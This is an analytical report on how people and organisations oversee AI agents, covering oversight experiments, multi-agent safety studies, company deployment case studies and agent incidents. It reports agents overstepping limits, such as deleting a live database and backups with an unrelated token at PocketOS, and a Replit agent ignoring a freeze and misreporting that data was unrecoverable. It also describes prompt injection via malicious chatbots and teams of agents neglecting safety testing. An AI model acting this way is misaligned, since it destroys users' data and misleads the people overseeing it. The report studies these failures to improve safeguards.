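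In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of ordinary tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, while a second relied on a model to review them. The third group wrote rules in advance for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule either always allowed such actions, required the agent to ask first or prohibited them.

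The rules gave the weakest protection. In the rules group, 148 of 245 unrequested actions went ahead, so about 40% were blocked. The automated reviewer blocked 14.5 percentage points more, and approval of every action blocked 20 points more, or roughly 60%. People who saw every request therefore still let through about two in five unrequested actions.

The problem was mostly what people did after writing the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but people didn't make better decisions about the remaining ones. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

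Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't identify which feature of the rules caused the difference. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes, because a person can be happy with an action they didn't request. Still, a deployer who lets staff write their own rules should check how many of those rules allow or block an action without asking someone. If the retailer's clerks choose "ask" for every kind of refund, the retailer still depends on their attention.

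Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that made automated checks fail, and sometimes contained a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, even when they felt confident.

The researchers recorded people's gaze, physiological signals and use of the software. These recordings showed that many participants who missed a defect had been active. Some had run generic checks that could not expose it, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file and ran a test would not distinguish these people from someone who had checked the file properly. For a refund, the equivalent of a silent defect is a payment with a complete form and a plausible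 explanation but no returned item. A warning that the warehouse has no record of the return would make the problem visible.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a scenario-based study, found that participants expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. This finding reflects people's expectations, not measured detection rates. The study also found that users needed prompting to remember the range of failures they had experienced, so a survey that only asks people what has gone wrong will probably miss some failures.

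Showing reviewers more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. When shown a long display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that greatly affected the answer. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

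Faster checking is useful if accuracy stays the same. The added confidence is less welcome, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion. Deployers testing a new approval screen should therefore measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, as well as asking whether they like the screen.

These experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many errors a real reviewer would catch. In Yan's simulation, seven of 18 actions were unrequested, so people were often reminded to stay alert. The refund agent, by contrast, makes one mistake in 200, and its clerk may review requests for months. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) summarises evidence that checking weakens under mental load, complexity and time pressure, the same conditions in which failures are most likely. This suggests that reviewers could perform worse in an office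 than the experiments indicate.

Other differences suggest that reviewers at work might catch more bad actions than participants do. A clerk could lose a job for approving a bad action, while a participant loses little. An expert in the retailer's returns would also know which claims look suspicious. Wiles and colleagues recruited people who review documents at work, but the documents came from an imaginary company, and participants had no colleagues to ask or earlier versions to compare.

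Real stakes must be large to motivate someone to look for rare errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose a clerk values the effort of a careful check at 50 cents, and the retailer pays a bonus for each error caught. If one refund in 200 is wrong and a careful check always finds the error, the bonus must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile (0.50 ÷ 1/200). If the agent improves to one error in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $500. For a small refund, that would far exceed the money at risk.

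### When agents share the work

Teams of agents can lose track of responsibility too, so adding more agents may not solve the problem of tired reviewers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the two software tasks, each team consisted of a project manager agent and eight programmer agents. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

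The first task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. The test set contained 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis, so even perfect software had to treat 27 people to reach 95%, which costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient.

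The teams' software caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software. The gap was largest with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, at 59 percentage points, or about 16 of the 28 patients. It was about 35 points for two other models and between one and five points for the remaining two.

The second task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views while keeping misinformation below 5%. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model will behave well in a team because it behaves well alone or in a team on a different task.

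Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the complete software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. Each programmer mostly kept to its own part, which is usually what a user wants from an agent, but nobody was assigned to check the complete software.

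A group chat, peer reviews and even reviews focused on safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The best results came when the project manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software.

The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team on the sepsis task. The last column shows how much of that improvement disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

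| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to work by getting somebody to test the whole system and act on the result. The document barely affected testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it makes agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Neither measure was dependable alone. The lead worked unevenly on two of the models, and the document helped only modestly. On the news task, using both brought four of the five models close to the single agent and partly closed the gap for the fifth.

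The evidence that the remedies work is stronger than the evidence for why they work. The researchers varied the arrangement themselves and ran each one about 30 times per model. But they didn't control which teams tested their software, and they relied on another Claude model to identify this behaviour in the transcripts. That model knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

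In a third set of tests, agents were asked to write consulting proposals, some for harmless projects and others for clients with aims such as evading sanctions. An AI judge rated proposals from teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents as less ethical than those from a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller.

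All the models came from one company. The researchers treated the single agent's choices as the standard for good behaviour, but a hospital might reject both that agent's software and the team's. The safety lead was also an agent, so it could repair the software but couldn't answer to the hospital's board for a missed patient. A deployer that copied this arrangement would still need to name a person who can answer to the board, and give that person the authority to stop the team.

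## How companies describe their own agent deployments

Experiments can show which arrangements help people catch errors, but the most detailed public sources on which arrangements companies choose are the companies' own accounts. In May 2026 IMDA added 14 good-practice cases to its framework, most a page or two long. They describe what an agent may do and who has to approve it, often down to individual types of action. They contain hardly any figures on errors, so a deployer can copy the designs but can't tell how well they work.

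### How Dayos sorts its IT requests

Dayos sells an agent platform called Hero and uses it to handle its own employees' requests for IT help. The agent reads each request, or ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

- Severity: how bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Reversibility: can someone undo the action?
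- Feasibility of human oversight: could a person realistically review each step?

The scores place each type of ticket in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the employee who asked confirms it, and closes the ticket | No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection afterwards |
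| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the categories used in bookkeeping, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, queries other systems, finds the probable cause and writes up a proposed fix | A qualified engineer must approve the fix before anything happens |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Putting new software into service, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Engineers do the work |

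Tier 2 is the most useful part of the design because the agent can freely do the slow work of investigating but needs consent to change anything. A retailer could apply the same design to its refund agent, with questions about an order's progress in Tier 1, refunds above $125 in Tier 2, and changes to a customer's bank details left to staff.

The tiers in the table can overlap. Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3, but giving an employee access to a shared folder could count as either. If the agent treats it as an access request, no engineer sees it before the agent grants access.

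Dayos also argues that errors in Tier 1 do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is true of most password resets. But if an impostor requested the reset, changing the password again won't recover any files the impostor copied in the meantime. The employee's confirmation wouldn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming. Dayos may verify identities in some other way, but it doesn't describe one.

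The main safeguard in Tier 1 is therefore the audit. The agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these records "biweekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks. In the second case, a mistake could go unreviewed for two weeks.

Dayos doesn't give the size of the cross-section, which strongly affects whether a reviewer will find errors. Suppose the agent closes 600 Tier 1 tickets in a fortnight and gets six wrong. A random sample of 30 has about a one in four chance of including any of them. The reviewer could improve the odds by adding tickets that employees reopened or that the agent marked as uncertain, but would still need the random sample to find errors the agent made confidently.

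Dayos also leaves its third question out of its description of the tiers, which covers only severity and reversibility. Readers can't tell how the company would handle a severe action that is too urgent for a person to review, such as locking a hacked account at three in the morning.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Other companies restrict their agents' role, the systems they can reach or the terms of a single job. OCBC, a Singapore bank, restricts the role. Staff at its private-banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, have to establish where a client's money came from and record it in a "source of wealth" memo. OCBC's agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft the memo according to internal guidelines. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. None can start work on its own or decide whether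 to accept a client.

Staff approve the final memo and, at an earlier stage, check the agents' assessment of the financial documents. The earlier check helps because a well-written memo can hide an omission. If an agent overlooks one of a client's three properties, the draft will still give a coherent account of the other two, but someone comparing a list of assets with the original documents is more likely to notice. An agent that only drafts can still influence a decision because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, its draft may anchor the reviewer. OCBC hoped for more consistent memos and less manual work, but doesn't report whether it got either.

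MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, needs rules that cover many agents at once, so it sorts them into five levels of agency according to factors such as what they can do, what data they can see and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick approval process, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels need a review by the team responsible for how the company's systems fit together, with testing where appropriate. For agents at the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces company policy while they run, and it intends to have this in place before it allows such agents.

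This directs scrutiny to the agents that need it most, but it also gives employees a reason to understate an agent's power. An agent can move up a level when someone connects it to a new tool. IMDA's account of MSD doesn't explain who assigns the level or when anyone rechecks it.

MSD also restricts agents that come built into other companies' software. By default, such an agent can act only within its supplier's own products. For example, an agent in the HR software could update an employee's record but not change anything in the finance system. MSD reasons that suppliers test their agents on their own products but may not have thoroughly tested how they act across several. However, many tedious office tasks consist of moving information between systems, so employees may have to keep doing those by hand.

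Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, sets new limits for every job. It uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, and before each run the HR director issues a digital credential that specifies:

- which employees' records the agent may use
- the rates for compulsory government contributions
- which expenses are eligible, with a cap on each
- the maximum bank transfer, equal to total base salary plus a margin

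A secure area of the hardware holds the salaries and bank details and does the sensitive calculations. The agent sees only reference codes and general reasons why an item needs attention. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that the credential doesn't allow, and keeps a log that Terminal 3 describes as tamper-proof.

If base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can't transfer more than $525,000, even if someone hides an instruction to transfer more in an expense claim. The HR director has in effect given approval in advance, so the limit doesn't depend on anyone staying alert during the run.

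However, the credential doesn't verify that a claim is honest, so a false taxi receipt below the cap would still go through. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will apply it to every employee, though the record will show who set it. Terminal 3 considers the risk of the agent leaking personal data "eliminated by design". An agent can't reveal data it never receives, but the company now depends on the secure hardware and on whoever manages it.

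### Who checks what

Four parties are accountable for PwC Singapore's report-drafting system: the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, a development team called the AI Factory, and the specialists who check each draft. The AI Factory handles changes to the underlying model, so specialists don't have to work out why the drafts have suddenly changed.

One way to test such a division is to invent a failure and see who would have to explain it. Suppose an outdated template leads a draft to cite a tax rule that changed last month. The specialist should have caught the error, and the owner answers for the use of the system as a whole. But IMDA writes that "PwC" keeps the templates current, and doesn't name any of the four parties as responsible for this. Unless PwC has assigned the job internally, the specialist who approved the draft would be the easiest person to blame. Testing five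 or six invented failures before launch would expose most such gaps.

Tencent's concern is the number of approvals. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can write, test and deploy software, and its default settings depend on the type of action:

- Reading files needs no approval.
- Editing files needs approval, which lasts until the end of the session.
- Running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) needs approval, which can then last permanently for that project or command.
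- Fetching something from the internet needs approval.
- Using an outside tool depends on rules that allow it, forbid it or make the agent ask, with an extra check the first time someone connects a new tool server.

In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval for shell commands can outlast approval for file edits, which seems odd because a shell command can also delete or rewrite files. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands. If a programmer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, but only if it recognises the addition as suspicious.

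CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in ordinary language. Tencent's example is a command that copies a whole database into a compressed backup file. The explanation describes the command as "a read-only operation" that won't change the original database. This is accurate, but it can direct attention away from the main risk, which comes from creating a second copy of the data. If the database contains customers' details, the programmer should ask who can open the backup folder.

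Users and organisations can change the defaults. Tencent suggests looser settings for prototypes and stricter ones for projects with access to sensitive data or live systems, but it doesn't report how many users loosen the settings or whether they do so mainly on low-risk projects.

X0PA sells recruitment software to other companies, so its customers' recruiters supervise it. People make the decisions at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. The software shows a matching score for each candidate and the reasons for the ranking. X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise common failures, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path or giving an unreliable assessment of someone with little recorded history. This is more helpful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because a recruiter can look for a career break or a change of profession.

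Whether the shortlisting checkpoint works depends on which candidates the recruiter looks at. If the agent ranks 200 applicants, a busy recruiter might open only the top 20 and reject two or three. The recruiter has then checked for bad candidates the agent ranked too high, but not for good ones it ranked too low. If the agent ranked a former nurse 150th because it misinterpreted her work history, the recruiter would not see the mistake.

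The same problem affects the feedback X0PA can use to improve the software, since recruiters can correct only the rankings they examine. Having them read ten randomly chosen applications from the bottom of the list would help, much as some teams in Pan and colleagues' study check a sample of high-scoring answers.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

Dayos expects to reconsider whether its agent could take on some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's collection, has employees screen outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and expects to end this screening once the agent is reliable enough. Neither company explains how it will decide that its safeguards or its agent are good enough. Companies planning a staged rollout should set those criteria in advance.

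Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) began rolling out coding agents to its programmers in October 2025, starting with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems that held less data. They could not connect the agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

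During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, simulated attacks on its safeguards and tested a procedure for approving MCP connections. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to programmers in other government agencies and then to contractors. Approved MCP connections will be available first within GovTech, starting with the design tool Figma.

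GovTech expands one thing at a time, which should make it easier to identify the cause if something goes wrong. In the first phase, programmers had to approve so many actions that GovTech now lets them run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where some commands need no approval. This reduces the number of approval requests without giving the agent free access to everything else.

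GovTech doesn't say what result would have stopped the second phase. It names practical problems it solved, such as faulty network settings, but gives no figures for harmful actions or errors. Since it was still building central logging during the first phase, its records of the early months may be incomplete.

Utah set numerical conditions for a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one company if the regulator responsible for it agrees. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app treats only mild to moderate acne with medicines for the skin, and sends severe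 cases to a doctor. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Nolla's description of the three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
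| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person | None given |

Before moving to the next stage, Nolla must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Pilots advance based on evidence rather than a schedule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and a company that misses a benchmark can't move on.

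A human is in the loop only in the first stage. In the second stage, a patient might use the wrong cream for a week before a physician sees the case. That is probably tolerable for acne, because most mistakes are minor and the patient can stop the treatment.

If a treatment seriously harms a share *r* of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm among *n* patients is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 patients without a serious event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%, and after 500, below about 0.6%. But at a rate of 0.6%, 60 of 10,000 later patients would be seriously harmed. The early stages can rule out common dangers, but rarer ones may appear only in the third stage, when physicians see the fewest cases.

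The 95% target is harder to interpret, as another Utah pilot shows. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and the company's physicians were to check renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget.

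A 91% agreement rate would miss Nolla's target. But *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by the State of Utah, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. If physicians agree with each other only about 90% of the time, an AI could reach 95% partly because reviewers defer to it. Nolla's physicians review prescriptions that the app has already written, so they may anchor on its answer. Having some of them prescribe before seeing that answer would be a better test.

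Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, the sample was small, and Utah has started an independent review. The state now requires each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately before the AI gains more autonomy over that group. The original threshold was 250 in total, so the AI could have gained more autonomy over antidepressants after only ten prescriptions for depression if the other 240 had been for blood pressure. Utah also removed two drugs from the list.

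Utah's medical board also challenged the pilot, objecting to the prospect of the AI authorising refills independently, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) acknowledges. It isn't clear how far the board's criticism led to the later changes. The board is an outside critic with professional standing and no stake in the product, and the companies in Singapore's collection don't mention having one.

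The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month agreement with Nolla, forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says companies in its pilots must carry insurance covering harm from the AI or self-insure.

Every prescription also goes out under the licence of a supervising physician. In Nolla's third stage, that physician may never have seen most of these prescriptions. This looks very much like a moral crumple zone. The company's liability makes the arrangement less unfair, but a physician in that position would be wise to insist on the right to stop the app.

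### What an outside reader can check

For Singapore's collection, MDDI invited cases that "demonstrate how agentic AI can be responsibly deployed", so a company whose agent had caused trouble had little reason to submit one. IMDA asks organisations to submit their own experiences and doesn't describe any check of their claims before publication. Dayos, Tencent, X0PA and Terminal 3 sell the technology they describe. OCBC, MSD and GovTech have less to sell, but they still benefit from looking careful.

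The figures the companies give are mostly about size, speed or cost.

| Company | Figures it gives | Figures a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos | 45 days to replace the old system, $121,000 a year saved on licences, share of tickets in each tier | Tickets the agent misclassified or resolved wrongly |
| OCBC | None on results | Omissions in drafts, and how many of them reviewers caught |
| MSD | Number of employees and levels of agency | Agents at each level, and actions the limits blocked |
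| Terminal 3 | None on results | Wrong payments, and valid payments the hardware blocked |
| PwC Singapore | Drafts take seconds | Errors in approved drafts, and time spent correcting them |
| Tencent | None on results | Share of requests approved, and harmful commands among them |
| X0PA | None on results | Override rate, and good candidates ranked too low |
| GovTech | Dates of each rollout | Harmful actions and near misses in the first phase |

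The companies may well measure these things privately, but without the figures, readers can't tell whether a deployment was worthwhile. Suppose Dayos's agent handles 20,000 tickets a year, of which 12,000 are Tier 1. If it gets 1% of those wrong, the 120 errors would have to cost about $1,000 each to cancel out the $121,000 saving. If it gets 5% wrong, they would have to cost only about $200 each. The saving also covers only the old system's licences, so a full account would subtract the cost of running the agent and paying engineers to review its proposals.

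Reported time savings raise the same difficulty. Cyber Sierra, which makes an agent that fills in security questionnaires, reports that a task of more than 100 hours at a Hong Kong financial institution now takes 15 minutes. It doesn't say whether the 15 minutes include a person checking hundreds of answers. Other deployers could learn more from a failure that Cyber Sierra describes than from the time saved. During development, the agent relied on expired documents, and the company fixed this by organising the source material so that the agent received only current versions.

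Two other cases in the collection describe tests designed to find faults. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. When helping people apply for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. It sometimes visited web addresses that a malicious chatbot told it to open. In the other case, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal data to employees who weren't entitled to it. Knovel used seven accounts, covered four areas of the business, asked increasingly indirect questions, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

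Both were trials rather than records of everyday use, and IMDA's summaries don't give failure rates. But Knovel's test is better evidence than a company's assurance that its access controls work, because an outside firm carried it out and another team could repeat it.

Readers can lose sight of these differences as the cases circulate. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* calls the cases "successful real-world implementations" and suggests that businesses compare their own practices with them. One of the law firm's lawyers contributed to the updated framework. The firm repeats Dayos's tiers and GovTech's phases without asking for error rates, so a manager who reads its summary could easily conclude that someone has shown these arrangements to work.

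A more useful case need not be much longer. The retailer might report that its agent paid 40,000 refunds between January and June, and that staff found 90 mistaken payments during their normal work. It could add that an auditor from outside the department checked a random 500 of these refunds against warehouse records and found four mistakes. That is 0.8%, or roughly 320 mistakes overall, so staff had probably missed more than two-thirds of them. With a sample of 500, the true number could be much higher or lower, but readers could see how the retailer reached its estimate and ask for a larger audit.

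## What incident reports show about responsibility

Each company in Singapore's collection was the only source on its own deployment. After a failure, the people involved often contradict each other in public, so readers can compare their accounts. Early accounts are still likely to contain mistakes, because the writers may be angry, short of information or worried about a lawsuit.

### How PocketOS lost its database

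PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's version, which he posted the next day. The agent came from Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to Crane, this is what happened on Friday 24 April:

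1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into login details that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
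4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.
5. The volume held the live database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

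On Sunday Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "stepped in fast" and had the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, measured from when he and Crane connected.

If recovery took only half an hour, most of the damage to the rental companies came from the day-long delay before it began. Crane had alerted Cooper in a public post on X within ten minutes of the deletion. He quotes Cooper's reply, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later in the same post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Neither man explains the delay, and investigators would miss it if they examined only the deletion.

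### Who could have changed each condition

Investigators of accidents in aviation and medicine usually begin with a timeline like the one above. They then list the conditions that allowed each step, and ask whether the outcome would have been different without them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to agents by sorting the causes into three types:

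- System-related factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training data.
- Contextual factors come from the situation it worked in, such as a malicious instruction on a web page.
- Cognitive factors are errors in how it handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

At PocketOS, the stray token was a contextual factor, and the agent's attempt to solve a login problem by deleting storage looks like a cognitive one. These categories help investigators look beyond the agent's last action, but they don't determine who is responsible. Asking who could have changed each condition is more useful for that.

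| Condition | Who could have changed it | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted storage without asking | Anthropic, by training the model to ask first; Cursor, by blocking the request | ABC News asked both for comment, and its article includes no answer from either |
| The agent could read the token | PocketOS, by storing it elsewhere; Cursor, by limiting which files the agent opens | Crane would not have stored the token if he had known what it could do |
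| The token allowed deletions | PocketOS, by creating a narrower one; Railway, by making the choice clear | Railway says narrower tokens existed but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Deletion was immediate, with no confirmation | Railway | It now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Railway, by deleting them separately; PocketOS, by keeping its own copy elsewhere | Railway had offsite copies, and now delays the deletion of backups too |

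Changing any one of these conditions would probably have prevented the loss or made it much shorter, so no single row is "the" cause. The table doesn't show how to divide the blame in percentages. Railway and PocketOS each appear in it three times, although each initially wrote mostly about what others had done.

The dispute over the token is partly about what counts as limiting it. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. But Crane also complains that he couldn't let a token change domains without letting it delete volumes, and the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token restricted to the staging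 environment might have prevented the deletion, unless staging and the live system shared a volume, which the two accounts leave unclear.

Crane pleads ignorance, which Thompson accepts as an excuse only if the person had no good reason to know better. Crane could have checked what kind of token PocketOS had created before leaving it in a file. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026), a blogger's response, praises much of Crane's analysis but argues that "the missing piece is himself".

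Railway's position is no stronger. Its dashboard, where customers manage their systems by hand, already gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion, so Railway evidently knew that people delete things by mistake. Its API had no such protection, even though the company was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. Crane notes that Railway had promoted its new connection for agents the day before.

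The responsibility of Anthropic and Cursor is harder to judge. Anthropic had the most influence over how the model tends to behave when something blocks its task, but it couldn't see PocketOS's files or know what the token allowed. Cursor was closer to the event, and Crane quotes its documentation as saying its guardrails can stop actions that would destroy live systems. He argues that PocketOS had paid for the best model and written explicit safety rules, as vendors advise, so the usual suggestion to buy something better didn't apply.

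PocketOS had two sets of rules against destructive actions, Cursor's and its own, and Crane writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". Both were instructions to the same model, which makes a joint failure less surprising. If each set failed once in 100 dangerous situations and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000. But a model that misjudges a deletion as harmless will probably ignore both sets, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. A limit in Railway's software would have been a second safeguard that didn't depend on the model's judgment.

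### Confirmation or delay

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Programmers debated this on the forum Hacker News, where many blamed Crane more than his suppliers. Several pointed out that an agent could answer yes to an ordinary "are you sure?" prompt. Others objected that requiring a person to approve every deletion would defeat the purpose of an API, which is to automate work. They preferred narrower permissions, a lock on important databases or a delay before deletions take effect.

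Railway chose the delay, announcing on 1 May that customers now had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as they already did for deletions made on its dashboard (Railway, 2026). This safeguard works even if nobody reads an approval request, so approval fatigue doesn't weaken it. But somebody has to notice the loss within those 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss an archive of old contracts until the next audit.

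Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own products for agents, with the sales claim that one product's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". A fixed set of tools prevents an agent from doing anything outside the set, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

### The records an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that help explain an incident: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Because much of this information is too sensitive to publish, they want developers and deployers to keep it and give it to investigators on request.

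In the PocketOS case, these records would be spread across several companies, and none of them could reconstruct the whole event from its own files. Cursor or PocketOS would have the record of the session in which the agent chose to delete the volume. Railway would have the request it received and the token's history, including the options PocketOS saw when creating the token. Anthropic would know how it had trained and tested the model.

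Crane also relied heavily on the agent's own account. When he asked why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing. Crane treats this list as a written confession, but the agent generated it after the deletion, in response to an accusing question, so it isn't a record of what led to the deletion.

In its reply, the agent claimed it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Investigators can still check this claim against the session log from before the deletion. If the same assumption appears there, the explanation is more credible. Otherwise, the agent may have made up a plausible story to fit the question.

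### Replit's agent and Amazon's "user error"

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database in similar circumstances. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing the agent and had told it to make no more changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives, and the agent told him that he couldn't restore them. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. At PocketOS, too, the backups looked lost when they weren't, so the first thing to do after a deletion is to have a person at the hosting company look for copies, whatever the agent says or the screen shows.

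Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Replit supplied the agent, the workspace and the database, so it could fix most of the problem itself. PocketOS bought these from different suppliers. Railway could change how its API handled deletions, but it couldn't stop Cursor's agent from searching through files, and neither company could make PocketOS keep an independent backup. A deployer that combines several companies' products has to check the connections between them itself, since no supplier is responsible for the whole.

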